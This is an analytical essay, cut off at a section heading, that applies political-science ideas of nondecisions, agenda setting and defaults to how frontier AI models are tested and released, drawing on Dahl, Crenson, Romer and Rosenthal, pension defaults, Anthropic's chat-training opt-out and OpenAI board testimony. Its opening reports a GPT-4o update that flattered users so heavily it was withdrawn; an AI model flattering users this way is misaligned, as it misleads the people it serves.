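# Nondecisions and agenda control in the release of frontier AI models

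## What a nondecision is, and how one can be shown

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some testers had found the model's manner slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, so nobody had to decide how much was acceptable. Political scientists use the term nondecision, in its broad sense, for an outcome that follows because a question never reached a body able to decide it, or because somebody kept it from getting there. A person or body able to keep a question away is a gatekeeper. Agenda control is the related power to choose which questions and options a deciding body considers, and in what form.

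The concept of a nondecision comes from a dispute among American political scientists in the 1960s over who ran American cities. It suits the release of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because a release involves many choices, and the developer's published documents mostly record the ones that somebody made. Matters that nobody decided leave less evidence. It has long been difficult to show that a nondecision occurred at all, and the concept's critics pressed this objection forcefully.

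### Counting wins in New Haven

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wanted a test of power that other researchers could check. He started from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he applied it to urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. The social theorist Steven Lukes describes the procedure in *Power: A Radical View* (2005). For each decision, Dahl noted who had started the proposal that won, who had vetoed somebody else's, and whose proposal had failed. He then added up the successes and defeats, and ranked the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential.

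The method depended on open disagreement. Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby argued that when two groups want different things and one gets its way, the observer has something close to an experiment. The study found, reassuringly, that different people prevailed in different issue areas, that no single elite ran the city, and that elected officials limited their plans to what they thought voters would accept at the next election.

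The weak point was the list of decisions. In 1960 E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* that "organization is the mobilization of bias". Any set of rules, committees and customs makes some disputes easy to raise and others nearly impossible, so "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". A researcher who counts only the disputes that took place therefore reproduces the bias of the place being studied.

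Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned that remark into a criticism of Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that power has a second face. Besides winning open fights, A can help to sustain the values and procedures that keep awkward issues out of public view. One of their examples came from Dahl's own study of New Haven, where Mayor Richard Lee had a panel of prominent residents, the Citizens Action Commission, to consider his redevelopment plans. The commission never initiated or vetoed anything, and Dahl thought it virtually powerless, though he noticed how good Lee was at guessing what it would support. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the record would look the same if the commission were so strong that Lee never dared to propose anything it disliked, so counting wins cannot show which account is right. They didn't think this kind of power required a conspiracy, and suggested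 that people who dominate a town may be unaware of it because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined a nondecision-making situation as one in which dominant values, the accepted rules of the game, existing power relations and the instruments of force, singly or together, prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished this from deciding not to act. A board that votes to postpone a matter has considered it, and anyone can ask its members why. They conceded that nobody can observe a nondecision directly. But an investigator can observe a grievance that people hold without pressing it and the rules and habits that stand in its way, and can study how the two interact.

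Bachrach and Baratz took their example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town, which the study calls "Springdale". The school administrators there had real complaints but kept quiet, knowing that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held most of the leading posts. Bachrach and Baratz admit that the administrators made a decision by keeping quiet, but nobody else decided anything about their complaints.

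In *Power and Poverty* (1970), the pair redefined a nondecision as a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting" of a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. In a passage Lukes quotes, they say that defenders of the existing order can suppress a demand before anyone voices it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches the deciding body or, failing all that, wreck it when officials carry out the policy. This definition is stricter than the broad one because the outcome has to protect those in charge. OpenAI's flattering update was a nondecision in the broad sense. Calling it one in the 1970 sense would take much more evidence, because somebody would have to show that silence about flattery shielded the company's decision-makers from a challenge.

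### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to find such evidence is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why some American cities made air pollution a political issue much later than others. He first showed that differences in pollution levels and population make-up could not alone explain the delay. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities, East Chicago and Gary, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

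US Steel had built Gary, which owed its prosperity to the company and had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its ordinance. On Crenson's account, as Lukes reports it, US Steel's influence over the air pollution issue in Gary went through three periods. For a long time nobody raised the issue, because of what people expected the company to do. Then some residents raised it, but for years they got nowhere. When the city finally passed an ordinance, largely under the threat of state or federal action, the company's presumed wishes shaped its contents. US Steel hardly did anything throughout. One campaigner, who would have preferred a fight, remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, "and pat you on the head". Because the company did so little, it would barely appear in a tally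 like Dahl's.

Crenson inferred from three points that the company had influence even though it did nothing. First, people would rather not breathe poison, so there is reason to think that Gary's residents would have wanted action if they had seen it as possible. Second, similar people did act in East Chicago, which had similar smoke but no single dominant employer. Third, the testimony of the Gary campaigners shows that the company's silence worked by giving them no position to argue against.

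Crenson then turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about dirty air. A strong party organisation generally held the issue back too, since clean air goes to everyone and gives a party no specific favours to hand out. But in cities where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to emerge, which Crenson attributed to the party's wish to bargain for industry's influence. He also found that one issue could crowd out another, as leaders tended to ignore air pollution where business development was a local concern.

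The comparison of Gary and East Chicago is weaker than it first looks, because the cities differed in their parties as well as their employers, and a single pair cannot separate the two effects. Data from the 51 cities help with this problem, but the interviews about reputation measure only what leaders believed about industry. Belief is the right thing to measure if people hold back because of what they expect, but it doesn't show whether US Steel would have fought an ordinance in 1950. Lukes, who admires the study, adds that the residents' preference for clean air assumes that pollution control would not cost them their jobs. That is a large assumption in a town with one big employer.

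### Objections from the other side

Polsby had raised the basic objection in 1963. For every event, infinitely many other things did not happen, and someone has to decide which of them matter. He was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and failed to get, but not a list drawn up by an outside observer. Raymond Wolfinger, who had watched Mayor Lee's administration at first hand, thought there were so many possible nondecisions that researchers of any political persuasion could find ones that suited them. He also argued that if people don't behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which.

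His most convincing criticism is that the 1970 definition is too broad to distinguish nondecisions from other decisions. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) remarked that under this definition a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision "every time he wins". The Baltimore fieldwork that Bachrach and Baratz published in the same book as their definition supports this criticism. They counted as nondecisions the appointment of conservatives to city boards, the appointment of liberal majorities to city task forces, and a business association's warm support for racial integration. They included the last on the ground that it helped to keep middle-class and militant Black residents apart.

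Wolfinger also collected cases in which the supposedly powerful kept quiet or gave way. In Seattle, a researcher had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of its leading figures favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have barred compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it in public, and it lost. In Springdale, the village board gave in to well-supported demands because its members feared that a rival slate would take their seats. Wolfinger also described how New Haven's mayor had won over the members of the city's commission, which by the early 1960s had something of a reputation for being under his control. This is the kind of evidence from outside the tally that Bachrach and Baratz had said the question needed, but it supported Dahl.

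Geoffrey Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the theory's central concept confuses two things. An official who quietly takes an item off an agenda exercises covert control. A custom that happens to favour some demands over others is a mobilization of bias, and it may well work against the people in charge. Because Bachrach and Baratz call both nondecisions, a reader cannot tell whether a given nondecision is evidence about anybody's power. Debnam accepted that inaction does bear on power if an investigator can show that it was intentional. He thought Crenson's study had reduced its 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts" and left out the actual life of each community.

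Lukes argued that power may have been exercised even when this is hard to show, in answer to the complaint that nobody can study what does not happen. He also explained what showing it would involve. Every claim about power, including Dahl's, implies the counterfactual that B would have done something else if not for A. In an open conflict, the counterfactual is clear because B has already said what B wants. Without open conflict, the researcher has to give other grounds for thinking that B would have acted differently and identify the means by which A prevented it. Lukes thought that Crenson had done both.

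Lukes also wanted to go further than Bachrach and Baratz. He called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional and theirs two-dimensional, because even they looked only for grievances that people already had. In a third dimension, power shapes what people want, so that no grievance forms. His evidence for this is indirect, and he admits that it can never be conclusive. It comes from what people do when control relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when a way out appears, as when members of India's Untouchable castes converted in large numbers to religions that proclaimed equality. The researcher usually still has to say what people would otherwise have wanted. The third dimension is of little use for studying a company's decisions, unless a comparable group under less pressure asked for something that the group being studied never mentioned.

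### Suppression, anticipation, exclusion and oversight

Splitting up the concept can answer Debnam's complaint. A question can go undecided in four rather different ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Suppression occurs when someone who knows of a question acts to keep it from the people who could settle it. According to Lukes's summary, the mayor and business leaders in Baltimore used appointments and task forces to deflect Black residents' demands before those demands could become threatening. Suppression can be shown by evidence that someone acted in this way, such as an instruction, a deleted agenda item, or a witness who remembers being turned away.

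In cases of anticipation, the person with the question expects a refusal and never asks. Carl Friedrich had called the general pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. The Springdale administrators and the early Gary campaigners are both examples. The gatekeeper's files will contain no record of the question, and the gatekeeper may not even know it existed, so the evidence has to come from the people who held back, such as an unsent draft, a private conversation or a later interview. It also matters whether they were right to expect a refusal, because a mistaken expectation calls for a different remedy from a correct one.

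Exclusion by rule or definition happens when a written rule fixes which matters a body hears and the question falls outside them. Nobody has to refuse the question or keep quiet for fear of a refusal. In AI governance the rule is usually a trigger definition, the wording that decides whether a review or a document is due. It might determine whether a system is a "frontier model", or whether an update has "substantially modified" an old one. Anyone can read the rule, so exclusion is the easiest of the four to document. If somebody chose the wording to keep a certain question out, the exclusion was suppression carried out in advance, but only the drafting history will show that intent.

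Plain oversight, where nobody thought of the question, is the hardest to establish, because an investigator who finds no trace may have missed one. In his discussion of unconscious power, Lukes offers a useful test, which is whether the actor could have known. A drug company that sells a medicine without knowing it is dangerous still exercises power over the people who take it, because it could have found out. Before anyone suspected that cigarettes were harmful, their makers could not have known, so they were not exercising power in this way.

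Real cases mix these. In Gary, anticipation came first, followed by years of stalled attempts. Crowded agendas also play a part. *Nondecision-Making*, an encyclopedia entry by Julia Jordan-Zachery (2018), names competition for limited agenda space, alongside threat, as a reason for exclusion. A full launch meeting can leave no time for an item that nobody there feared. Two barriers may also be present at once, each enough to keep the question out. Lukes makes the corresponding point about two people who each press B hard enough to get the result, so that neither alone made the difference. In such cases, removing only one barrier won't repair the procedure. Staff who are free to speak up will still get nowhere if the committee's terms of reference rule their subject out.

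### Five questions for any case

Together, the concept's critics and defenders set a fairly clear standard of proof. It consists of five questions, which can be tried out on the case of Gary.

1. What was the question? In Gary it was whether the city should restrict industrial smoke.
2. Who knew of it? Local anti-pollution campaigners did, and so did the executives who agreed with them that the air was terrible.
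3. Who could have decided it? The city government could, as East Chicago's had already shown.
4. What kept it from them? For years it was the company's reputation, and later the company's refusal to take any position.
5. What happened instead? The city had no effective ordinance until 1962, and the smoke continued.

The second question meets Polsby's demand, because if someone at the time knew of the matter, and better still wanted it settled, the investigator did not make it up afterwards. It also separates oversight from the other three histories. The third question rules out many false cases, since a matter that nobody had authority to decide points to a gap in the law or the organisation, which can exist without any gatekeeper having acted. The fourth asks for Lukes's mechanism. The fifth is easy to neglect, but something always happens even when nothing is decided, and anyone arguing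 for a nondecision in the strict sense of 1970 would naturally look at who gained from it.

None of the five supplies the counterfactual. An investigator would need to compare the company with another that faced the same question and did put it to a vote, or compare the same company before and after it added a step to its procedure.

### Measuring what a community does not discuss

A comparison can also reveal questions that nobody has complained about. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two communities that write rules for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf and increasingly have to deal with agents built by other firms. One community was developing ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone may join the discussion, and proposals advance by rough consensus without a formal vote. The other maintains A2A,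 a protocol that Google began and gave to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. A steering committee of eight corporate representatives now governs it.

The study covers 4,323 public forum posts, code proposals and comments, excluding bot messages and very short entries. A language model sorted these into 19 themes. Trust and security mechanisms made up 34.5% of the ERC-8004 records and 4.0% of the A2A records, while documentation and examples made up 2.1% of the ERC-8004 records and 10.8% of the A2A records. Openness did little to spread participation. On a scale where 0 means that everyone has equally many ties to other contributors and values near 1 mean that a few people have nearly all of them, ERC-8004 scored 0.804 and A2A 0.779.

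"Topics absent from the docket become embedded defaults", Wang and Zhang write, so they propose that protocol designers regularly audit what their community is not discussing, as well as what it is. The proposal is a good one, but the figures behind it need careful reading. ERC-8004 contributed only 142 records and A2A 4,181, so the 34.5% is about 49 records and the 4.0% about 167. In absolute terms, the corporate project discussed trust more. ERC-8004 is also a scheme for letting agents deal with each other without prior trust, so one would expect its records to discuss trust under any form of governance. Wang and Zhang note that the A2A committee's meetings, Google's design reviews and its talks with partners all take place outside the public record. A topic missing from the public forum may have been discussed fully in one of those settings.

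The method also misses any question that neither community raised, because the 19 themes came from the records themselves. It can only show what one community neglects relative to the other. An audit of any company's launch meetings would have the same limit, so the auditor needs a list of questions from another source, such as user complaints, incident reports, or the concerns of people who don't attend the meetings.

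### The steps of a frontier release

To identify who could have decided a question about an AI model, one has to know at what stages people make decisions about it. A formal decision point is a step at which a named person or body must say yes or no and has the authority to stop the release. Most public information about these points comes from safety frameworks, which are published rules stating which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them.

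The versions that three large developers published in 2025 have a similar structure. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final determination to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached one of its listed levels of dangerous ability. Developers often revise these texts and rename the committees, but the important details in any version are who must approve what, and before which step.

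| Step | What usually happens | Who has to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer commits computing power and data and trains the model | Executives approve the spending; a safety approval applies only where a framework sets conditions on development itself |
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own systems begin to use the model | Depends on whether the framework covers internal use, and above what scale or ability |
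| Testing | Staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and other faults | Nobody, unless the model fails a blocking test |
| Sign-off | A review group reports on results and safeguards | Named executives or a governance body: the main formal decision point |
| Staged release | Selected customers or a small share of users get the model first, then everyone | Product staff widen access, normally under the approval already given |
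| Updates | The developer changes the model's behaviour, often under the same name | Depends on whether the change meets the trigger definition for a new review |
| Retirement | The developer sets a date and withdraws the model | Product executives; the frameworks deal with dangerous abilities and seldom with withdrawal |

Deployment, in the wide sense, means putting a model to use, whether by the public, by selected customers or inside the company, so it covers several of these rows. A blocking test is one whose failure is meant to stop a launch. Other tests only add results to the record, and often to the system card (which some companies call a model card), a document on the model's tests and risks that the developer publishes with a release. A reader of the card cannot always tell which results could have stopped the launch.

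Even the sign-off has a limited agenda. Under the framework, the executives decide roughly whether the model has reached a listed level of danger and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. None of them covers a model's tendency to please users excessively. Such a problem reaches the executives only if somebody raises it, and whoever prepares the papers for their meeting has agenda control in the textbook sense.

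At the steps without a formal decision point, the process carries on. Staff keep using the model, the update reaches more users, and the old version stays available or is shut down on the planned date. Each of these is a fallback, which is what happens if a proposal fails or nobody decides, and it can settle an outcome as firmly as a vote.

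## How the fallback shapes a decision: school budgets, pensions and chat data

A fallback also matters when people do vote. Voters who can only accept or reject a proposal compare it with what happens if they reject it, so whoever writes the proposal can ask for more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, with American school districts and similar local bodies in mind, where officials draw up a budget and residents approve or reject it in a referendum.

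### One offer, yes or no

Economists had usually assumed that political competition pushes public spending towards the level the median voter wants, with as many people wanting more as wanting less. If one candidate promises too much, a rival can promise something nearer the middle. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that a budget referendum has no rival proposal. One person or group, the "setter", controls what goes on the ballot, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get the fallback, which the law usually fixes in advance and which might be last year's budget or no budget at all.

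Let q be the fallback budget and m the budget the deciding voter likes best. Suppose this voter dislikes a budget $100 above m exactly as much as one $100 below it. The voter will then accept any proposal at least as close to m as q is. When q is below m, that means any budget from q to 2m − q. A setter who wants the largest budget, as Romer and Rosenthal assumed school superintendents generally do, proposes 2m − q and wins.

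Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $1,000 per student. If the fallback is $900, the setter can get $1,100. If it is $400, the setter can get $1,600, and if it is nothing, $2,000. Each dollar cut from the fallback adds a dollar to the budget the setter can get. Once the fallback reaches $1,000, the setter can't improve on it and leaves it in place.

The exact formula depends on the voter disliking too much and too little spending equally. Romer and Rosenthal's proofs require only that each voter has one ideal level of spending and grows less satisfied as spending moves away from it in either direction. This is enough to show that, when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further never lowers the budget that passes.

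Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, Congress was considering a reform whose supporters hoped to cut waste by making federal programmes justify their whole budgets afresh at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a guaranteed minimum budget might restrain spending better, because if the fallback is zero, an agency that runs something indispensable can threaten legislators with losing it. They also credited agenda control with always producing a decision, whereas under open majority voting each proposal can lose to another without end.

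### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the model. A school district there could raise a certain amount without a vote, but needed voters' approval to raise more. State law based that amount on the district's finances in 1916, with an increase of 6% a year. In many districts the amount was zero. Superintendents in 1971 could not change their district's 1916 finances, so the fallback varied between districts for reasons outside the setter's control.

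Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts whose fallback was just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3% higher than comparable districts just above it, though the standard error leaves a wide range of roughly 4% to 25%. The average proposal was $957 per student, so a 14.3% difference is worth well over $100. Voters had reason to take the threat of closure seriously, since failed votes had closed schools in some districts for several months.

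The study supports a jump at the point where schools would have to close better than the smooth dollar-for-dollar trade in the formula. The statistical model assumes that all fallbacks below that point are equally frightening, and the theory makes no firm prediction above it once the setter is unsure who will vote.

Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. Districts received state aid averaging about $229 per student whether or not a budget passed, but the spending figures fit best if voters did not count this money. Had they counted it, nearly all of them would have seen that their schools could open without a yes vote. Ladha and colleagues inferred this from budgets and election results, not from asking voters, so the finding depends on their model being right. If it is, people vote according to what they believe the fallback to be, even when they are mistaken.

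In the simplest version of the model, a setter who knows what voters want never loses, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first vote. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three, and four needed four. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. Some voters probably changed their minds, or turned out for the first time, as the schools came closer to closing.

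Later studies mostly support the role of the fallback. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that in Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, large districts used low fallbacks, and the implied threat of closure, to get more spending than the median voter wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter would have chosen. The assumption that setters want the largest possible budget evidently doesn't hold everywhere.

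All these studies compare different districts, and places with low fallbacks may differ in ways that the statistics don't account for. A change in Oregon's law partly avoids this problem. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets through the threat of a low fallback. Voters still faced a single proposal from the same officials, but they had less to fear from rejecting it.

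### Bargaining over six weeks of testing

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI model release. The reviewers think the model needs six more weeks of testing. The executive who proposes the launch wants none. The executive makes one offer, and if the reviewers reject it, company rules impose a fixed delay. Assume the reviewers dislike one week too much testing as much as one week too little.

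The reviewers want six weeks of testing. If the rules impose 14 weeks when they reject the executive's offer, rejection leaves them eight weeks from their ideal. Launching today leaves them only six weeks from it, so they accept an offer of no testing. If the rules instead impose eight weeks, the reviewers end up two weeks from their ideal by rejecting, so the executive has to offer at least four weeks.

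| Delay if the reviewers reject the offer | Offers they would accept | Testing that results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 0 to 12 weeks | 0 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 3 to 9 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks only | 6 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 0 to 12 weeks | 0 weeks |
| 14 weeks | 0 to 14 weeks | 0 weeks |

The reviewers do best when the fallback is exactly what they want. A weak fallback gives them little. If a government's silence counts as permission, for instance, the fallback is zero. A very severe fallback also gives them little, because they don't want to use it. If a company announces that any failed review will halt a launch for months, its reviewers may become more reluctant to fail anything.

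This result depends on how much the reviewers mind delay. Suppose they think a missing week of testing is twice as bad as an unnecessary one. The executive then has to offer two weeks instead of none under the 14-week rule, and five instead of four under the eight-week rule. Reviewers who don't mind delay at all would reject anything less than the full six weeks under either rule. Judging a review procedure therefore requires knowing what reviewers would face if they refused an offer, such as a missed launch date or the anger of colleagues.

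### Keeping the question back

A gatekeeper has a different power, which is to make no offer. Suppose the model will launch today unless a safety committee intervenes, so the status quo is zero weeks of testing. A manager decides whether to refer the matter to the committee, which can then set any delay it likes. The manager would like two weeks of testing, while the committee would choose six.

The manager wants two weeks of testing. Launching today falls short of that by two weeks, and six weeks of testing would exceed it by four. Because launching today is closer to what the manager wants, the manager says nothing and the model launches untested, which makes the launch a nondecision.

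Both sides would have preferred two weeks to none. Two weeks was the manager's ideal, and it would have left the committee four weeks short of its own ideal instead of six. They miss this outcome because the committee can impose more than two weeks once the question reaches it. If the committee could only accept or reject the manager's proposal, the manager would propose two weeks and the committee would agree. The manager would also raise the question if the committee credibly promised never to impose more than three weeks. Without such limits, the manager would raise it with a committee that wanted three weeks but not with one that wanted six. The committee's caution therefore keeps the question from reaching it, much as US Steel's reputation kept air pollution off the agenda in Gary.

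The obvious remedy is to let somebody else send questions to the committee. Limiting the committee's powers would also help in this example, but it would bind the committee even when six weeks was the right answer.

People may also fail to ask because making a proposal is too much work. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, assembled 7,511 votes on school bonds, which are loans for buildings and equipment, in eight American states between 1995 and 2017. In a typical year, a district had only about a one in twelve chance of proposing a bond. In their model, a district proposes one only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of making the proposal. A manager who must write a 40-page paper before a committee will consider an issue faces the same calculation, even if they don't want to hide the issue.

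### Where real reviews depart from the model

In a later essay, *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The release example assumes that the dispute has one dimension, that the executive knows what the reviewers want, and that there is only one offer. Real release reviews can break all three assumptions.

Reviewers of a launch may care about the model's safeguards and who gets access to it, as well as testing time. School bonds also cover several issues, and Biasi and colleagues found that voters preferred more classroom space while districts preferred improvements such as athletic facilities. A setter can put popular and unpopular items into one question. In June 2022 a Californian high school district asked voters to approve $275 million for a list that included science labs, ventilation, earthquake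 safety and arts facilities. The measure needed 55% of the vote and got 55.71%. A launch proposal that combines a strong safeguard with a short test period likewise makes it harder for reviewers to object to the test period alone.

The setter and the voters can both be poorly informed. The Oregon superintendents who lost their first vote had misjudged either the voters or the turnout. An executive may also misjudge the reviewers, who have some reason to exaggerate how much delay they would accept. Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what the setter wants and know the status quo better than the proposal. Trustworthy endorsements may help these voters decide. An outside evaluator could help a release committee in the same way, particularly when the committee's other information comes from the team that wants to launch.

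Repeated offers can favour either side. Reviewers who expect a better offer next week have less reason to accept this one. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals to a group of sophisticated voters, adapting each to what has already passed. Even without being able to make binding promises about later proposals, the setter gets its best possible outcome whatever the initial fallback, provided that preferences meet a condition that holds in rich policy spaces, such as disputes over how to divide money.

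If a release committee voted on many issues in this way, changing the fallback would do little, and its members would need the right to make their own proposals. A single reviewer with a veto is better protected, because they never have to accept anything worse than the fallback. The company's procedure determines which description fits. The simple model is most useful when a committee faces a single important choice, such as whether to launch on Thursday.

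The argument also assumes that whoever makes the proposal can't change the fallback. In Oregon, law and history fixed it. But a company's executives can often change theirs, for instance by announcing a launch date, which makes any delay more embarrassing. They then control the proposal and, in part, how bad it would be to reject it.

### When people leave the default alone

In all these examples, people compare the offer with the fallback and choose. But people often leave a form unopened or a switch unchanged without making that comparison. A fallback that takes effect because nobody did anything is usually called a default.

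Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that changed its default almost by accident. Until late 1997, the company gave every new full-time employee a form about its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Employees had to return the form within 30 days and state whether they wanted to join. The company then moved to a telephone system. New employees had to call a number to enrol, and those who never called stayed out.

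Carroll and colleagues compared about 2,200 people hired under the old system with about 2,300 hired a year later under the new one. After three months, 69% of the first group had enrolled, against 41% of the second. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and to 5 points after three and a half years. The second group took 30 months to reach the enrollment level the first had reached in three. Many of those who had not called evidently wanted to join, or came to want to, but had put it off.

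The comparison is imperfect because the company switched from paper to telephone enrolment at the same time, and Carroll and colleagues had no data to separate the effect of that switch from the effect of dropping the required choice. Employees under the old system also believed that missing the 30-day deadline meant waiting until January, which might have hurried some of them. But if that explained the whole difference, the two groups should have had equal enrolment after a year, and they didn't. Other changes made the plan more attractive around that time, which should have raised enrolment under the new system and narrowed the gap.

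The old form also had a default, since the company treated a missing form as a refusal. But the company didn't advertise this, and only about 5% of employees failed to reply. Carroll and colleagues think that most people returned the form because it came in a packet with legally required forms, and because the personnel department followed up with those who forgot. A required choice apparently doesn't need a heavy penalty if people are asked to make it when they are already filling in forms.

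Automatic enrolment, where employees are in the plan unless they opt out, has an even larger effect. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which it raised participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points compared with an opt-in system. About three quarters of participants initially kept both the default contribution and the default investments. They also cite studies of organ donation, car insurance and consent to marketing emails in which people similarly tended to keep the default.

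This inertia works in the opposite direction from the threat in Romer and Rosenthal's model. An Oregon superintendent who wanted a large budget benefited from a fallback that voters would hate, whereas an employer who wants staff to save does better to make saving the fallback. A low fallback raises school spending but reduces staff saving, so anyone changing a fallback needs to know whether people are comparing it with the alternative or ignoring it.

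In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring people to choose is best when their needs differ widely and they tend to procrastinate. A default is better when most people would want the same thing, or when they know too little to choose well. The researchers thought people should be required to choose how much to save, but that the choice of investments probably called for a clear default.

### Anthropic's switch for training on chats

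On 28 August 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would begin training new models on users' conversations with its chatbot Claude, if they allowed it. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of its programming tool Claude Code from those accounts, but not business customers or developers who reach the model through its API. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Previously, Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who had switched the setting on.

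New users chose when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up window, which The Verge described in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025). The window announced an update to the company's terms in large letters, above a big black "Accept" button. A switch below the button, in smaller print, allowed the use of chats in training, and Anthropic had already set it to "On". Users could press "Not now" to postpone the choice until 28 September, a deadline that Anthropic later moved to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, anyone who wanted to keep using Claude had to choose, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

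The design combines both kinds of fallback. Like Oregon's voters, users had a single offer on the new terms as a whole, and they would lose the service if they refused it. On training they had a real choice, because they could turn the switch off, press "Accept" and keep using Claude. The deadline therefore required them to answer but let them say no. However, the switch was already on, so a user could meet the requirement by pressing the largest button on the screen without noticing the question about training. The pension form also required a reply, but employees had to write yes or no themselves.

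How often that happened is unknown. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its list of policy changes gives the share of users who left the switch on. The pension figures can't supply the missing figure, since joining a savings plan takes more effort and involves more money than flicking a switch. Anthropic could find out by showing some new users a version with neither answer selected and comparing the results.

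Anthropic justified the change by saying the data would improve its models' skills, help it detect harmful content and reduce the number of harmless conversations its systems flag by mistake. People who opt out would also benefit, which is an argument for a default that encourages sharing, as some countries have for organ donation. But users tell chatbots very different things, and someone who discusses an illness may have much more reason to object than someone who asks for recipes. By Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, such differences favour requiring users to choose, with nothing selected in advance. Their model also assumes a planner who cares only about the choosers' welfare, whereas Anthropic itself gains from the data.

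Saying yes is also harder to reverse than saying no. If a user says yes, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. Switching the setting off later keeps new and stored chats out of future training, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the data stays in models already trained and in training runs that have already started. A user who begins with "Off" can switch it on the next day and lose nothing. When people are likely to miss a question, the safer default is the answer they can still change later, which here would have been "Off".

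## OpenAI's releases of 2022 and 2023: which board had to be asked

A manager who expects a safety committee to be too cautious may not refer a model to it, as in the gatekeeping example above. Former directors of OpenAI have testified that something similar happened to them in 2022 and 2023. Their evidence became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. Musk had helped to found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Most of the trial concerned money and promises from OpenAI's early years, but the jury also heard how the company had launched its models.

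Two boards are easy to confuse here. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the nonprofit had direct oversight of development and deployment decisions, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* (2025). The Deployment Safety Board was a separate panel that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, created to review potentially risky models before users got them, according to trial coverage by the Bay Area news service Local News Matters.

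Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were also directors, and they knew what the company was about to launch. Witnesses who complain that nobody told "the board" mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

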